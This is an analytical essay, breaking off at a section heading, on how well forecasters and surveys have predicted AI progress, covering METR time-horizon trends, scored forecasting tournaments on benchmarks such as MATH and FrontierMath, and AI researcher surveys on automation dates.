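On 20 November METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), with much longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report in The Information that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. METR's 2025 extrapolation had put week-long tasks two to four years away, but models could finish them, at least in software, after twenty months. Going from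 one hour to a 40-hour week takes 5.3 doublings, which would have taken about 37 months at the original pace.

### Cotra's forecast for 2026

On 14 January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, forecast the longest 50% time horizon METR would measure by the end of the year. The leading model was then Claude Opus 4.5, at about five hours. The long-run trend implied somewhat under 20 hours (Cotra 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). Cotra raised this to a median of 24 hours because recent progress might have been faster, with a 20th percentile of about 15 hours and an 80th of about 40.

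A few weeks later Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, and METR measured its time horizon at about 12 hours. The table shows what different rules give for Opus 4.6's release and for the date Cotra was forecasting, starting from five hours in late November 2025. The damped rule is the seven-month trend with its growth rate cut by an illustrative 5% every month.

| Rule | Early February 2026 | End of 2026 |
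|---|---|---|
| Doubling every 7 months, damped | 6.3 hours | 13 hours |
| Doubling every 7 months | 6.4 hours | 18.5 hours |
| Doubling every 4 months | 7.7 hours | 49 hours |
| Doubling every 89 days | 9.0 hours | 115 hours |

Her forecast of 24 hours was 0.4 doublings above the seven-month trend from the long record and one doubling below the four-month trend from the recent record. Whether she extrapolated slightly too far or not far enough depends on which record is used. The 89-day figure was not yet public when she made the forecast, although the old suite already gave 109 days for the period since 2024.

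Opus 4.6's reading of 12 hours is above all four February figures, but it doesn't reliably favor the steep rules, because METR's 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours contains all four. The interval spans 3.6 doublings, or about two years of progress at the seven-month pace, while the seven-month and four-month rules were only 0.27 doublings apart in February. Even at the end of the year they are only 1.4 doublings apart, so a reading with that much noise could not reliably separate them. Understanding AI quotes METR's David Rein as saying, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it."

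The reading also moves with the analyst's choices, as METR showed by recalculating it in several ways.

| Calculation for Claude Opus 4.6 | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| METR's standard method | 12.0 hours |
| Treating every attempt on tasks under 15 minutes as a success | 9 hours |
| Adjusting for noise in the task lengths | 7.6 hours |
| Leaving out tasks that are public | 7.2 hours |
| Leaving out public tasks and adjusting for noise | 5.3 hours |

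In the 15-minute row, a better record on short tasks produces a shorter 50% horizon. Occasional failures on very easy tasks flatten the fitted curve, and a flatter curve crosses 50% at a longer task length. Removing those failures steepens the curve, which shortens the 50% horizon but nearly doubles the 80% horizon, to over two hours.

The adjustment for noise corrects for errors in researchers' guesses at how long tasks take. METR estimates that a guess is within a factor of four of the truth only 80% of the time. The tasks that look longest therefore probably include many whose length researchers overestimated, and a model that solves them gets too much credit. The size of this correction is very uncertain, and METR could not rule out either no effect or a 60% cut. Among the public tasks, Opus 4.6 did much better than its predecessor on a handful of machine-learning problems. Anthropic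 told METR that it had not trained on any of these tasks, and METR suspects that the drop mostly shows how much a few tasks can matter.

Cotra did not take the 12 hours literally either. She was more impressed that, of the 19 software engineering tasks in the suite that METR estimated would take a person more than eight hours, Opus 4.6 solved 14 at least some of the time. That count does not depend on a fitted curve. She also cited examples from outside the suite, such as agents writing a C compiler. In March she guessed that the horizon would pass 100 hours by the end of the year, if it could still be measured.

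The November figure of about 40 hours is 0.7 doublings above her January median and right at her 80th percentile. For that date, the seven-month rule gives 16 hours and the four-month rule gives 39. The November figure is much stronger evidence for the faster rate than the February reading, but it is not decisive because METR changed the suite between the two. Her March guess looks too high compared with the November figure, but the year was not yet over.

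### A jump that came late

By contrast, progress in 2025 was slower than Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, had thought it might be. He had thought there were fairly good arguments for very fast progress that year, because companies were greatly expanding reinforcement learning, a training method that rewards a model for successful attempts. On that view, the 50% horizon might have reached eight hours by August. GPT-5 came out that month with a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, 1.8 doublings short of that.

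Greenblatt put the doubling time at about 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 in 2024 and 210 historically. But he thought the data fitted a one-time jump when OpenAI released o3, followed by a return towards the old rate, and he expected a doubling time of about 170 days for the next two years. He cut his probability that AI would fully automate AI research by the start of 2029 from about 25% to about 15%, and his probability for 2033 from about 50% to 45%.

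Extending GPT-5's original horizon at his rate of one doubling every 170 days gives 4.8 hours for early February 2026, just below the interval for Opus 4.6. Starting instead from GPT-5's 3.6 hours on the revised suite gives 7.5 hours, well inside that interval. By November the two projections reach about 16 and 24 hours, both below the reported working week. Models reached the eight-hour mark about six months after the August date he had considered possible.

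His case is a reason to doubt that forecasters of AI should always lean upwards. Someone who bet in early 2025 on progress breaking above the trend would have lost by August, and someone who then extrapolated from the slower recent months would have forecast too low for 2026. Progress was hard to judge even during the slower months. In November 2025, METR described OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max as an on-trend improvement, with a time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes. It then measured Opus 4.5, released the same month, at nearly five hours.

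### Did progress speed up in 2024?

The choice of rate now makes a large difference to the forecast. A horizon of 40 hours would grow in two years to about 430 hours if it doubled every seven months, and to about 4,000 hours, roughly two working years for one person, if it doubled every 3.6 months.

The evidence for a real acceleration includes METR's own estimate of the doubling time since 2024, which is less than half the long-run figure. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks, also began to rise about twice as fast in early 2024. Reinforcement learning is a plausible cause, since it was expanding quickly in this period and works best where a computer can check the answer, as in coding and mathematics. Developers could multiply their spending on it quickly while it was a small share of the total, but some analysts expected the faster rate to fade in 2026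 or 2027, when that share would no longer be small.

Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, gives the strongest reason to suspect an artefact. METR's curve assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Fithian instead estimated the relationship from data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. It was close to a straight line over most of the range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so a 20-minute task was hardly harder for AI than a 3-minute one. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains.

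Leading models crossed that flat stretch at about the time the trend steepened. GPT-4o, from May 2024, had a horizon of 5 or 6 minutes on the revised suite, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, had one of about an hour. That is a doubling every 12 or 13 weeks. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4.5, all above the flat stretch, the horizon rose from 60 minutes to 320 in nine months, a doubling every 16 weeks. A rate calculated from two models is rough, and both horizons are noisy. Still, the flat stretch could explain some of the speed in 2024 but hardly any in 2025, when the horizon grew much faster than the old pace of one doubling every seven months.

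Errors in the human times matter less for the trend than for any single horizon. If every task length is too long by the same factor, every horizon is too long by that factor, and the line moves up without changing its slope. The pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, carried the uncertainty in human times through the whole calculation and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variant, although counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47%. Only a proportional error that grows or shrinks with task length would change the slope. ErnestScribbler could not test one possible source of such an error, which is that METR may have given its harder tasks to stronger people.

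In *General capability*, Lewis (2026) makes the broader objection that AI capability has no good scale. To say that progress sped up, one needs a unit that always represents the same amount of improvement, as a degree Celsius always represents the same difference in temperature, and no benchmark provides one. This is a good reason not to conclude from any single chart that progress is "twice as fast". It matters less for forecasts of the horizon itself, since a forecaster can extrapolate METR's measurements and check the result against the next one without knowing how much improvement a doubling represents. The problem returns when METR changes the tasks, or when someone uses the horizon to forecast something else.

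Cotra suggests that the horizon, measured in solo human hours, could start growing faster than exponentially once AI systems can reliably do two-week tasks. A month of software work usually divides into smaller pieces, whereas an hour of debugging does not, so such systems might manage much longer projects by splitting them up. The horizon also depends on the kind of task. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that it is around 20 times longer on one class of easily checked software tasks than on METR's suite, rather than the roughly fourfold gap its author had expected. By contrast, Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, finds far shorter task lengths in work inside OpenAI and Google. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's November update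 included tasks that call for judgement, and that METR's staff found none of the evaluations AI systems designed for them useful.

AI progress may have accelerated further in late 2025. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on internal evidence from the company. According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times, probably in large part because AI was doing AI research. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better successors.) Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the estimate. The estimate is also hard to reconcile with the November time horizons. If progress on the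 horizon had doubled in speed, its doubling time should have dropped to two months or less. The reported doubling time of 3.6 months is no faster than the pace since 2024, unless that figure averages the newest models with older ones.

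## Scored forecasting tournaments, 2021 to 2025

In a forecasting tournament, an organiser puts the same dated questions to many people, collects a probability distribution from each and scores the distributions when the outcomes are known. Four tournaments since 2021 have included questions about AI that now have answers. They provide F in the error formula, which is what people expected on the day they answered and cannot be obtained from a fitted curve.

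### The Hypermind contest

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, whose research group had released MATH, commissioned forecasts of the best score on four benchmarks on 30 June of each year from 2022 to 2025. Two were MATH and MMLU. The third, Something Something v2, tests whether a system can recognise what is happening in a short video. The fourth, CIFAR-10 robustness, measures how often a system still names small pictures correctly after someone has altered them slightly to fool it.

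Hypermind's regulars earn money by forecasting accurately, but these questions offered little. Each benchmark had a $5,000 prize pool, spread over the four dates and shared by 60 to 70 people, so the average forecaster could expect about $80 per benchmark. One participant, who finished 70th of 146 in the 2022 round, recalls in *Personal forecasting retrospective* missing badly on two questions, as the crowd did.

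| Benchmark | Median forecast for June 2022 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Something Something v2 | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| CIFAR-10 robustness | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The MATH and MMLU outcomes fell outside the crowd's 90% credible intervals, and the other two fell inside. Progress was slower than forecast only on the robustness benchmark. Steinhardt found this worrying because it suggested that capabilities were improving faster than safety properties, but one benchmark is weak evidence for such a general claim.

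The crowd's median forecasts for accuracy on MATH at the three later dates were 21%, 31% and 52%. These forecasts implied that the odds of a correct answer would roughly double every year, from about 1 to 13 in 2021 to roughly even in 2025. Steinhardt wrote at the time that the 2025 forecast was a big update for him and that he could not see how the forecasters had reached it. Eli Lifland, a forecaster in the contest, also doubted that progress would be so fast. The best system reached even odds three years earlier than forecast. By 2025 the leading systems were scoring above 97% on MATH-500, a set of 500 problems from the benchmark.

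As Ajeya Cotra and the journalist Kelsey Piper recounted in the newsletter Planned Obsolescence in 2023, the researchers who built MATH had found that accuracy rose very slowly as models grew, and had concluded that substantial progress would need better algorithms as well as larger models. Better algorithms arrived within eighteen months. Google's Minerva, which set the 50.3% record, was a language model with extra training on mathematical text. It wrote out its reasoning step by step and took a majority vote over many attempts. So the crowd had already forecast faster progress than the trend in model size implied, and most of its error on MATH came from a break in that trend.

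The narrow intervals are harder to excuse. According to Cotra and Piper, the forecasters thought a score above 20% extremely unlikely, although researchers had tried only a few models on the test, and none with step-by-step reasoning. Scores on new benchmarks had jumped before. On LAMBADA, which asks a system to supply the last word of a passage, the best score rose from 7.3% to 49% within a year of the benchmark's publication.

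A second forecast is evidence against blaming the errors on low pay and a poor interface. Steinhardt paid about $2,500 to Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a strong record and a particular interest in AI, to predict the best MATH score in 2026. The group used a tool that allowed a distribution of any shape. Minerva's 2022 score was at about the 75th percentile of Samotsvety's distribution for 2026.

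#### The second year

By June 2023 the records were 69.6% on MATH and 86.4% on MMLU. Hypermind had taken new forecasts until mid-August 2022, so the crowd had seen the first jump. Steinhardt reported in *AI forecasting two years in* that the MATH result fell within the crowd's range this time, but the MMLU result was far above it. In July 2022 the crowd's median forecast for MMLU had been 72.5%. Steinhardt wrote then that combining Minerva's mathematical training with the methods of Chinchilla, a DeepMind model that better balanced size and training data, should already give about 74%, which was more than the crowd expected after another year of research.

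To help separate the two cases, suppose a forecaster in mid-2022 had followed a simple rule and assumed that the odds would grow by the same factor again over the next year.

| Benchmark | Mid-2021 | June 2022 | Same growth in odds repeated | June 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 6.9% | 50.3% | 93% | 69.6% |
| MMLU | 44% | 67.5% | 88% | 86.4% |

The MMLU projection allows for guessing, which earns 25% on a test with four options per question. Both projections treat the first two scores as a year apart. The 2021 records were somewhat older, and dating them to the months when the benchmarks appeared lowers the projections to about 86% for MATH and 80% for MMLU. With either dating, the crowd extrapolated too little on MMLU. On MATH the rule would have overshot by at least 17 percentage points, so it was sensible to be cautious about expecting the jump to repeat. Each line ran through only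 two points, so nobody could have known in mid-2022 which benchmark would stay on its line.

Steinhardt's own forecasts for 2023 were close to both outcomes. He used a different method, listing the improvements he thought researchers might make, guessing how many points each was worth and estimating how many would happen. Most of those he listed for MATH did happen. He had forgotten that larger models usually also train on more data, and that a new system can be worse than an earlier one in some respects. GPT-4, for example, had less specialised mathematical training than Minerva.

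He ranked the Metaculus crowd and himself about equal in first place and Hypermind's forecasters last. That ranking rests on two questions, and he was judging his own forecasts. A participant who commented on *AI forecasting two years in* suspected that Hypermind's traders knew less about AI, and that the site's plot of the current score beside each question led uninformed forecasters to predict values close to that score.

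### The Metaculus tournament

In 2019 the foundation Open Philanthropy commissioned a larger tournament on Metaculus, with prize money and 111 questions that came due between six months and more than six years later. The questions covered benchmark records, computing power, the number of new papers in various branches of machine learning, and economic indicators such as the market value of technology companies. Open Philanthropy (2023) analysed the 69 questions that had clear outcomes by June 2023, using the site's combined forecast when each question closed.

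The analysis used the percentile at which each outcome fell in the forecast distribution, with the scale reversed for questions where a lower number meant faster progress. Over all 69 questions, the outcomes were spread evenly across the percentiles, as they would be for an unbiased forecaster, but this was because opposite errors in different categories cancelled out. Forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated both computing power and the number of papers. Their economic forecasts were also slightly high, but the error was small enough to be due to chance.

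When forecasts were too high, they were often far too high. The outcome fell below the forecast's 10th percentile more often than between the 10th and the 50th. If the forecasts had been well calibrated, it would have fallen between the 10th and the 50th four times as often as below the 10th.

Open Philanthropy's analyst suggested that AI improves quickly on well-defined tests while attention and practical effects lag behind, but had doubts about this reading. Paper counts over six months may depend more on conference deadlines than on growth, and some of the computing-power questions were about supercomputers that scientists mostly use for simulations. Most of the questions also came due before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 or soon after that of GPT-4 in March 2023, so the finding comes from a period when far fewer people used AI.

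The analysis used a logarithmic score for overall accuracy, which is zero for a forecast that spreads probability evenly over the permitted range and rises with the probability placed near the truth. The crowd averaged 0.70 on the AI questions, and about 70% of its forecasts scored above zero. The average for all numerical questions on Metaculus was 2.17. These averages are only loosely comparable, because a very wide permitted range makes high scores easier, but the AI questions seem to have been harder than most or to have drawn less careful forecasts. A mixture of top Metaculus forecasters and AI safety experts answered a smaller set of AI questions in 2019 and 2020. Their forecasts averaged 1.77 on eleven numerical questions and showed no bias.

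Neither the number of forecasters nor the time until the outcome predicted the score. The first result is not very surprising, because between 25 and 100 people answered each question, and a crowd of 25 may already get most of the benefit of averaging. The second is surprising, because errors normally grow as forecasts reach further ahead, even when a trend holds. But the estimate is imprecise, with a 95% interval of −0.002 to 0.002 for the effect of one unit of time on the score. If the unit was a day, as seems likely, the data are consistent with the score falling by 0.7 for each extra year, which is as much as the crowd's average score.

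### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were superforecasters, who had proved accurate in earlier tournaments, mostly on geopolitical questions, and experts on AI, climate change, nuclear war, pandemics and other threats to humanity. They first forecast alone, then in separate superforecaster and expert groups. The organisers then merged each superforecaster group with an expert group, and the members argued again before submitting new forecasts, according to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023). The institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that the organisers rewarded both accuracy and written reasons that improved other people's forecasts.

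By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. Four of these concerned AI achievements: the best scores on MATH, MMLU and QuALITY (a test of reading comprehension on long passages), and the date of a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* (2025) gives the probability each group had assigned to what happened. For a score, the only sensible reading of this is the probability of a result at least that high.

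| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups' forecasts were too low on all four, and the superforecasters' were lower. Some of them had evidence of fast progress. In the first stage, the superforecasters' 95th percentile for the 2024 MATH score was 55%, and Minerva reached 50.3% at about the time those forecasts were due. One participant cited Steinhardt's first-year results in the written discussion: "So I take that as a warning to not underestimate future progress!" The superforecasters later raised their forecasts, but their final ones still gave less than a one in ten chance to the MATH score that followed.

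The Olympiad result surprised other forecasters too. After Minerva, the Metaculus crowd shortened its estimate of the time until an AI gold medal from about ten years to about seven. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in three years, although none solved the hardest of the six problems. In July 2026 several systems scored 42 out of 42, according to *Hurtling through 2026* (2026).

Steinhardt had expected experts to do worse than professional forecasters because his colleagues had predicted little progress in conversation. In *AI forecasting two years in*, he attributed the experts' better performance partly to selection, since people who volunteer forecasts probably know more, and partly to the greater effort people make when a question is formal and some money is at stake. On MATH, the experts may also have heard about Minerva before the first deadline.

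#### The same tournament on green technology

The same superforecasters who underestimated AI progress overestimated progress in climate technology. Green hydrogen, made with renewable electricity, cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, compared with median forecasts of $4.50 from superforecasters and $3.50 from experts. Machines that remove carbon dioxide directly from the air captured about 10,000 tonnes in 2024, compared with median forecasts of 320,000 tonnes from superforecasters and 600,000 from experts. The carbon capture forecasts were too high by about five doublings for superforecasters and six for experts, a larger miss than any crowd made on an AI benchmark.

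This makes it hard to attribute the AI errors to a general reluctance to predict change. The experts forecast more change than the superforecasters on the AI questions and on both green technologies, which made them more accurate on AI and less accurate on the green technologies. Perhaps people who work in a field tend to expect more progress in it, and AI happened to progress quickly. Another plausible explanation is that a developer can raise a benchmark score by releasing a new model, while expanding hydrogen and carbon capture requires companies to finance and build plants. Two questions on climate technology are too few to show which explanation is better.

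#### Human forecasters against simple rules

The institute also scored two mechanical forecasts on the resolved questions, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. Individual superforecasters and experts did not beat either forecast. Both groups did beat a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. The gap between the best and worst groups of tournament participants was 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant.

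The simple rules did well partly because many questions were about rare events that didn't happen, such as an attack, or about quantities that change slowly. A rule that predicts no change is almost unbeatable on the first kind and does fairly well on the second, but it would have done very badly on the MATH benchmark, where scores rose quickly. The result is therefore weak evidence on whether people forecast AI worse than a formula does. It shows that accuracy over a mixed set of questions can hide large errors on the few where something important changed.

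Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. This gave weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule, but not that it beat the trend rule. Combining forecasts removes errors that individuals make in different directions, but it can't remove an error that nearly everyone shares, as in the AI forecasts.

Discussion did not reliably improve forecasts either. On the cost of the largest training run in 2030, the experts initially gave much higher forecasts than the superforecasters. After the groups talked, the experts lowered their forecasts and the superforecasters raised theirs by a smaller amount. The correlations between people's accuracy on the resolved questions and their views on humanity's long-run prospects were all close to zero.

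### The AI Digest survey for 2025

AI Digest, a website that explains AI developments, invited anyone to make AI forecasts for 2025 in a survey that ran from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025. Respondents competed for places on a leaderboard, and 421 remained after filtering. The organisers advertised on social media, through a mailing list and among people they knew. According to *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* (2025), some well-known AI researchers shared their own answers, which may have brought in their followers.

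The 421 participants were an unusual group. Of them, 73% reported some professional or academic experience in AI, usually five years or less. Half expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030, and three quarters saw more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to an outcome as bad as human extinction, according to Epoch AI. Almost any self-selection bias should have pushed these forecasts up.

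Five questions concerned benchmarks, including two not yet mentioned, RE-Bench and OSWorld. RE-Bench is a set of seven open-ended machine-learning problems. The supplied starting code scores 0 and a strong engineer's solution scores 1, so a better solution scores above 1. OSWorld tests everyday computer use, such as copying figures from receipts into a spreadsheet. Computer science students completed 72.4% of its tasks.

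| Benchmark | Best score shown to respondents | Median forecast | Outcome | Error in doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.60 (0.61 after o3) | 1.1 | 1.13 | −0.04 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% (71.7% after o3) | 88% | 80.9% | +0.8 |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% | −1.5 |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | −0.8 |
| FrontierMath | 2% (24% after o3) | 40% | 40.7% | −0.04 |

Errors are measured in score for RE-Bench and in odds for the other four benchmarks. The miss on SWE-bench Verified is smaller than the miss on OSWorld in percentage points, but in odds they are the same size and in opposite directions. The OSWorld figure is the least reliable, because the benchmark's maintainers changed most of its tasks in July 2025 and about a tenth of the tasks depend on live web pages.

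The forecasts labelled "After o3" came from people who answered the survey after OpenAI announced its o3 model on 20 December. About a third of the people on the leaderboard had already answered by then. The announcement raised the best FrontierMath score from 2% to 24%. The median forecast was about 30 points below the eventual outcome among people who answered before the announcement, and about 10 points above it among those who answered later. The overall median of 40% looks like the survey's best forecast because it combines one group that was much too low with a larger one that was somewhat too high.

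In May 2025, Epoch AI's analyst thought the FrontierMath record would clearly pass 50% and that even 75% was not unreasonable. He blamed his overestimate partly on reading too much into o3's jump. A large group of interested people had extended a two-point trend too far after a dramatic second point. Griffin and Tversky's theory predicts this response to striking evidence of little weight.

#### Why Cybench came out low and SWE-bench Verified high

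A few dozen respondents explained their forecasts in writing. Some expected developers to withhold high scores on Cybench because such scores would suggest that a model could carry out real attacks and would invite scrutiny. Anthropic did publish its result for Claude Opus 4.5, which solved 32 of the 39 tasks the company had set up from the original test's 40. Cotra noted this in Planned Obsolescence, where she reviewed her own answers.

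Respondents gave several reasons to expect scores on SWE-bench Verified to rise. They argued that reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, suit this sort of programming, and that developers were tuning their models for a benchmark they liked to feature in product announcements. Some added that benchmark scores usually climb fast once they pass the middle of the S-curve, so the record of 72% should soon reach the ceiling of about 90%. These arguments were reasonable, but scores fell short of the forecasts, and Epoch AI could not say why. Faulty questions don't account for the shortfall. The usual estimate is that 5 to 10% of the problems have errors, and the many models that Epoch AI had run solved 87% of the problems between them, though no single model solved that many.

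The starting figures may be part of the answer. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) reported two problems with them. The organisers told respondents that the record on Cybench was 35%, unaware that the US government's AI safety institute had already measured 45% with OpenAI's o1. And o3's 71.7% on SWE-bench Verified counted the best of five tries at each problem. The survey's rules allowed only one try, and under them the record in December was 62%. The 24% starting figure for FrontierMath had a similar flaw. OpenAI had reported it on a benchmark that it had commissioned and for which it had most of the answers. The highest score that Epoch AI later measured for o3 was about 18.7%.

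One can estimate how much this mattered by taking the growth in odds implied by each median forecast and applying it to the better starting figure.

| Benchmark | Start shown | Better start | Median forecast | Same growth from the better start | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench | 35% | 45% | 62% | 71% | 82% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 71.7% | 62% | 88% | 83% | 80.9% |
| FrontierMath, answers after o3 | 24% | 18.7% | about 50% | 42% | 40.7% |

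The correction removes two fifths of the error on Cybench and most of it on the other two. It is rough because it assumes that respondents multiplied up from the figure they were given, and few explained their calculations. Some of the lower SWE-bench forecasts plainly started from the older record of 55%. But the correction moves all three forecasts closer to the outcome, one up and two down. The survey also gave respondents an outdated starting figure for its revenue question, and their forecasts were much too low. Much of the apparent error in forecasting progress may have come from misjudging the current level.

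The scenario *AI 2027* also started its SWE-bench Verified forecast from 72%. It predicted 85% by mid-2025, but the best score was 74.5%, according to *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. The AI Futures Project wrote both the scenario and the grading, and helped to run the survey.

#### How wide the forecasts were

Respondents could also add an 80% credible interval, and about a third did. Across the five benchmarks, 557 of 684 intervals (81%) contained the outcome, almost exactly the 80% expected. The share ranged from 70% for Cybench to 87% for SWE-bench Verified. These intervals were much better calibrated than those from the first year of the Hypermind contest, when the crowd's 90% intervals missed half the outcomes.

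Forecasters who expected human-level AI by 2030 gave higher benchmark forecasts than the rest and scored slightly worse on average, though the difference could easily be due to chance. Three AI Futures Project staff members who shared their names finished 10th, 16th and 41st of 413. They gained most over other forecasters on Cybench and the question about public concern. They did worst on SWE-bench Verified and RE-Bench, where they predicted too much progress, according to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. Cotra came third overall even though her forecasts were too high on nearly every benchmark except FrontierMath, which she forecast a week before the o3 announcement.

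The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its official ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median respondent gave a 60% chance that the cybersecurity rating would rise and a 65% chance that the model autonomy rating would, and both did. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks the median was 30%, and that rating rose too. Under OpenAI's rule, it could rise if models either helped experts devise new kinds of threat or gave substantial help to people with only basic training. Many respondents expected models to do neither, but models did the second. This last question was hard to settle because OpenAI rewrote its risk framework in April 2025. In May the organisers expected to leave it unresolved, but by the end of the year they had resolved it as yes.

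### What a tournament can establish

A tournament records forecasts before the outcome is known, which rules out the hindsight that colours most accounts of who saw AI coming. It also records the probabilities forecasters gave to other outcomes, not just their best guesses. The Hypermind crowd's main failure on MATH in 2022 was giving almost no probability to scores above 20%, which a list of median forecasts would not have shown.

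A major weakness of the tournament evidence is that the scores depend on few separate events. MATH and MMLU supplied the headline results of the Hypermind contest in both years and two of the four AI results in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Both records in June 2023 came from GPT-4, one of them from a version with further training on mathematics. Adding forecasters does not fix this, because 421 people answering five questions about one year are still tested on only one year of AI progress.

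Comparing tournaments is also risky because they drew on different kinds of forecasters. Benchmark forecasts were far too low in 2021 and about right for 2025. Forecasters may have learned, but the 2021 group were professional forecasters with no special knowledge of AI, while the 2025 group follow AI closely and mostly expect it to transform the world within years. If the 2025 survey had reached Hypermind's regulars, its medians would probably have been lower. The 2025 group had also seen benchmark scores repeatedly outrun forecasts for several years.

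The choice of questions may also help explain why forecasts were often too low. Organisers look for new, hard benchmarks that people care about, so a forecast usually begins near the bottom of the S-curve, just before several companies start working to raise scores. Scores were 6.9% on MATH when Hypermind's forecasters first saw it and 2% on FrontierMath when the 2025 survey opened. Organisers rarely asked about tests that developers ignored. Robustness on CIFAR-10 was a partial exception, and progress there fell short of the forecasts. A tournament on a random sample of all published benchmarks might well find fewer forecasts that were too low, though nobody has run one.

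Comparisons within a single tournament avoid several of these problems, since the same people answer under the same rules. The split between benchmarks and other measures on Metaculus, and the split between AI and climate technology among the superforecasters, therefore deserve more weight than any average score. The o3 announcement comes closest to an experiment, but different people answered before and after it, which may explain some of the difference. An organiser could run a better test with almost no extra work by showing half the respondents one starting figure and half another, or five past scores to one group and two to the other, and then comparing their forecasts.

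## Surveys of AI researchers and expert panels

Most tournament questions come due within a few years, but the largest surveys of AI researchers ask about events that may be decades away, such as when machines will be able to do every job. AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has run such a survey four times among people who publish at leading AI conferences. Its paper *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* reports that 352 people answered in 2016, 738 in 2022, 2,778 in 2023 and 1,580 in 2024. Researchers answered the last survey in December 2024, but the results came out only in 2026. By then, at least one of the events had already happened, almost three decades before the survey's forecast date.

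### How a survey arrives at a date

AI Impacts asks some respondents for the years by which an event has a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of having happened, and asks others for the probability that it will have happened within fixed periods, such as 10, 20 and 50 years. It then fits a smooth curve through each person's three answers, averages the curves, and takes the year in which the average crosses 50%. Grace (2022), in *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*, calls the result "a complicated aggregate forecast".

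Surveys can ask for the year by which an event reaches a given probability, or for its probability by a given year. The answers should agree, so someone who thinks an event has an even chance of happening by 2045 should answer 50% when asked about 2045. In practice, people asked about fixed years tend to give answers that imply later dates, probably because they give cautious, low probabilities for near years, and a few low probabilities shift the whole fitted curve later. Using both wordings in every round keeps the effect roughly constant over time, but it doesn't show which wording better reflects what people believe.

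Forecasts depend heavily on how the survey describes the event. In *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, some participants gave dates for "high-level machine intelligence", meaning that unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Others gave dates for "full automation of labor", meaning that every occupation could be fully automated. The forecasts reached 50% probability in 2047 for the first and 2116 for the second, a gap of 69 years. The dates should be nearly the same, because machines that can do every task can do every occupation. Participants who gave dates for full automation had first considered particular jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver, and thinking about one hard job may have made full automation seem further away. Sarma and colleagues list such framing effects among the main limitations of expert surveys.

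A single date from these surveys is not very informative, but changes in the dates between rounds are more so because the questions stayed nearly identical, according to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023).

| Round | Even chance that machines can do every task | Even chance that machines can do every occupation |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | about a century away (median answer) |
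| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |

Between 2016 and 2022, the date by which AI researchers gave machines a 50% chance of outperforming humans at every task hardly moved. Over the next fourteen months it moved 13 years earlier, and the equivalent date for automating all occupations moved 48 years earlier. ChatGPT and GPT-4 both came out in that interval. AI Impacts' *2023 AI survey of 2778 six things* notes that the 2023 survey also drew on six publication venues instead of two. Part of the shift could therefore come from a change in who answered, though the survey team considered the two pools similar.

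A forecaster who uses evidence well should not be able to predict which way their own forecast will move next, because if they expected to bring the date forward next year, they would have reason to do it today. Repeated moves in one direction are therefore a sign that the earlier forecasts were biased, though a 13-year jump after two famous products could equally be an overreaction to striking evidence. The surveys' shorter-term milestones can be used to check which explanation is right long before the forecast dates arrive.

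### Milestones that came early and milestones that came late

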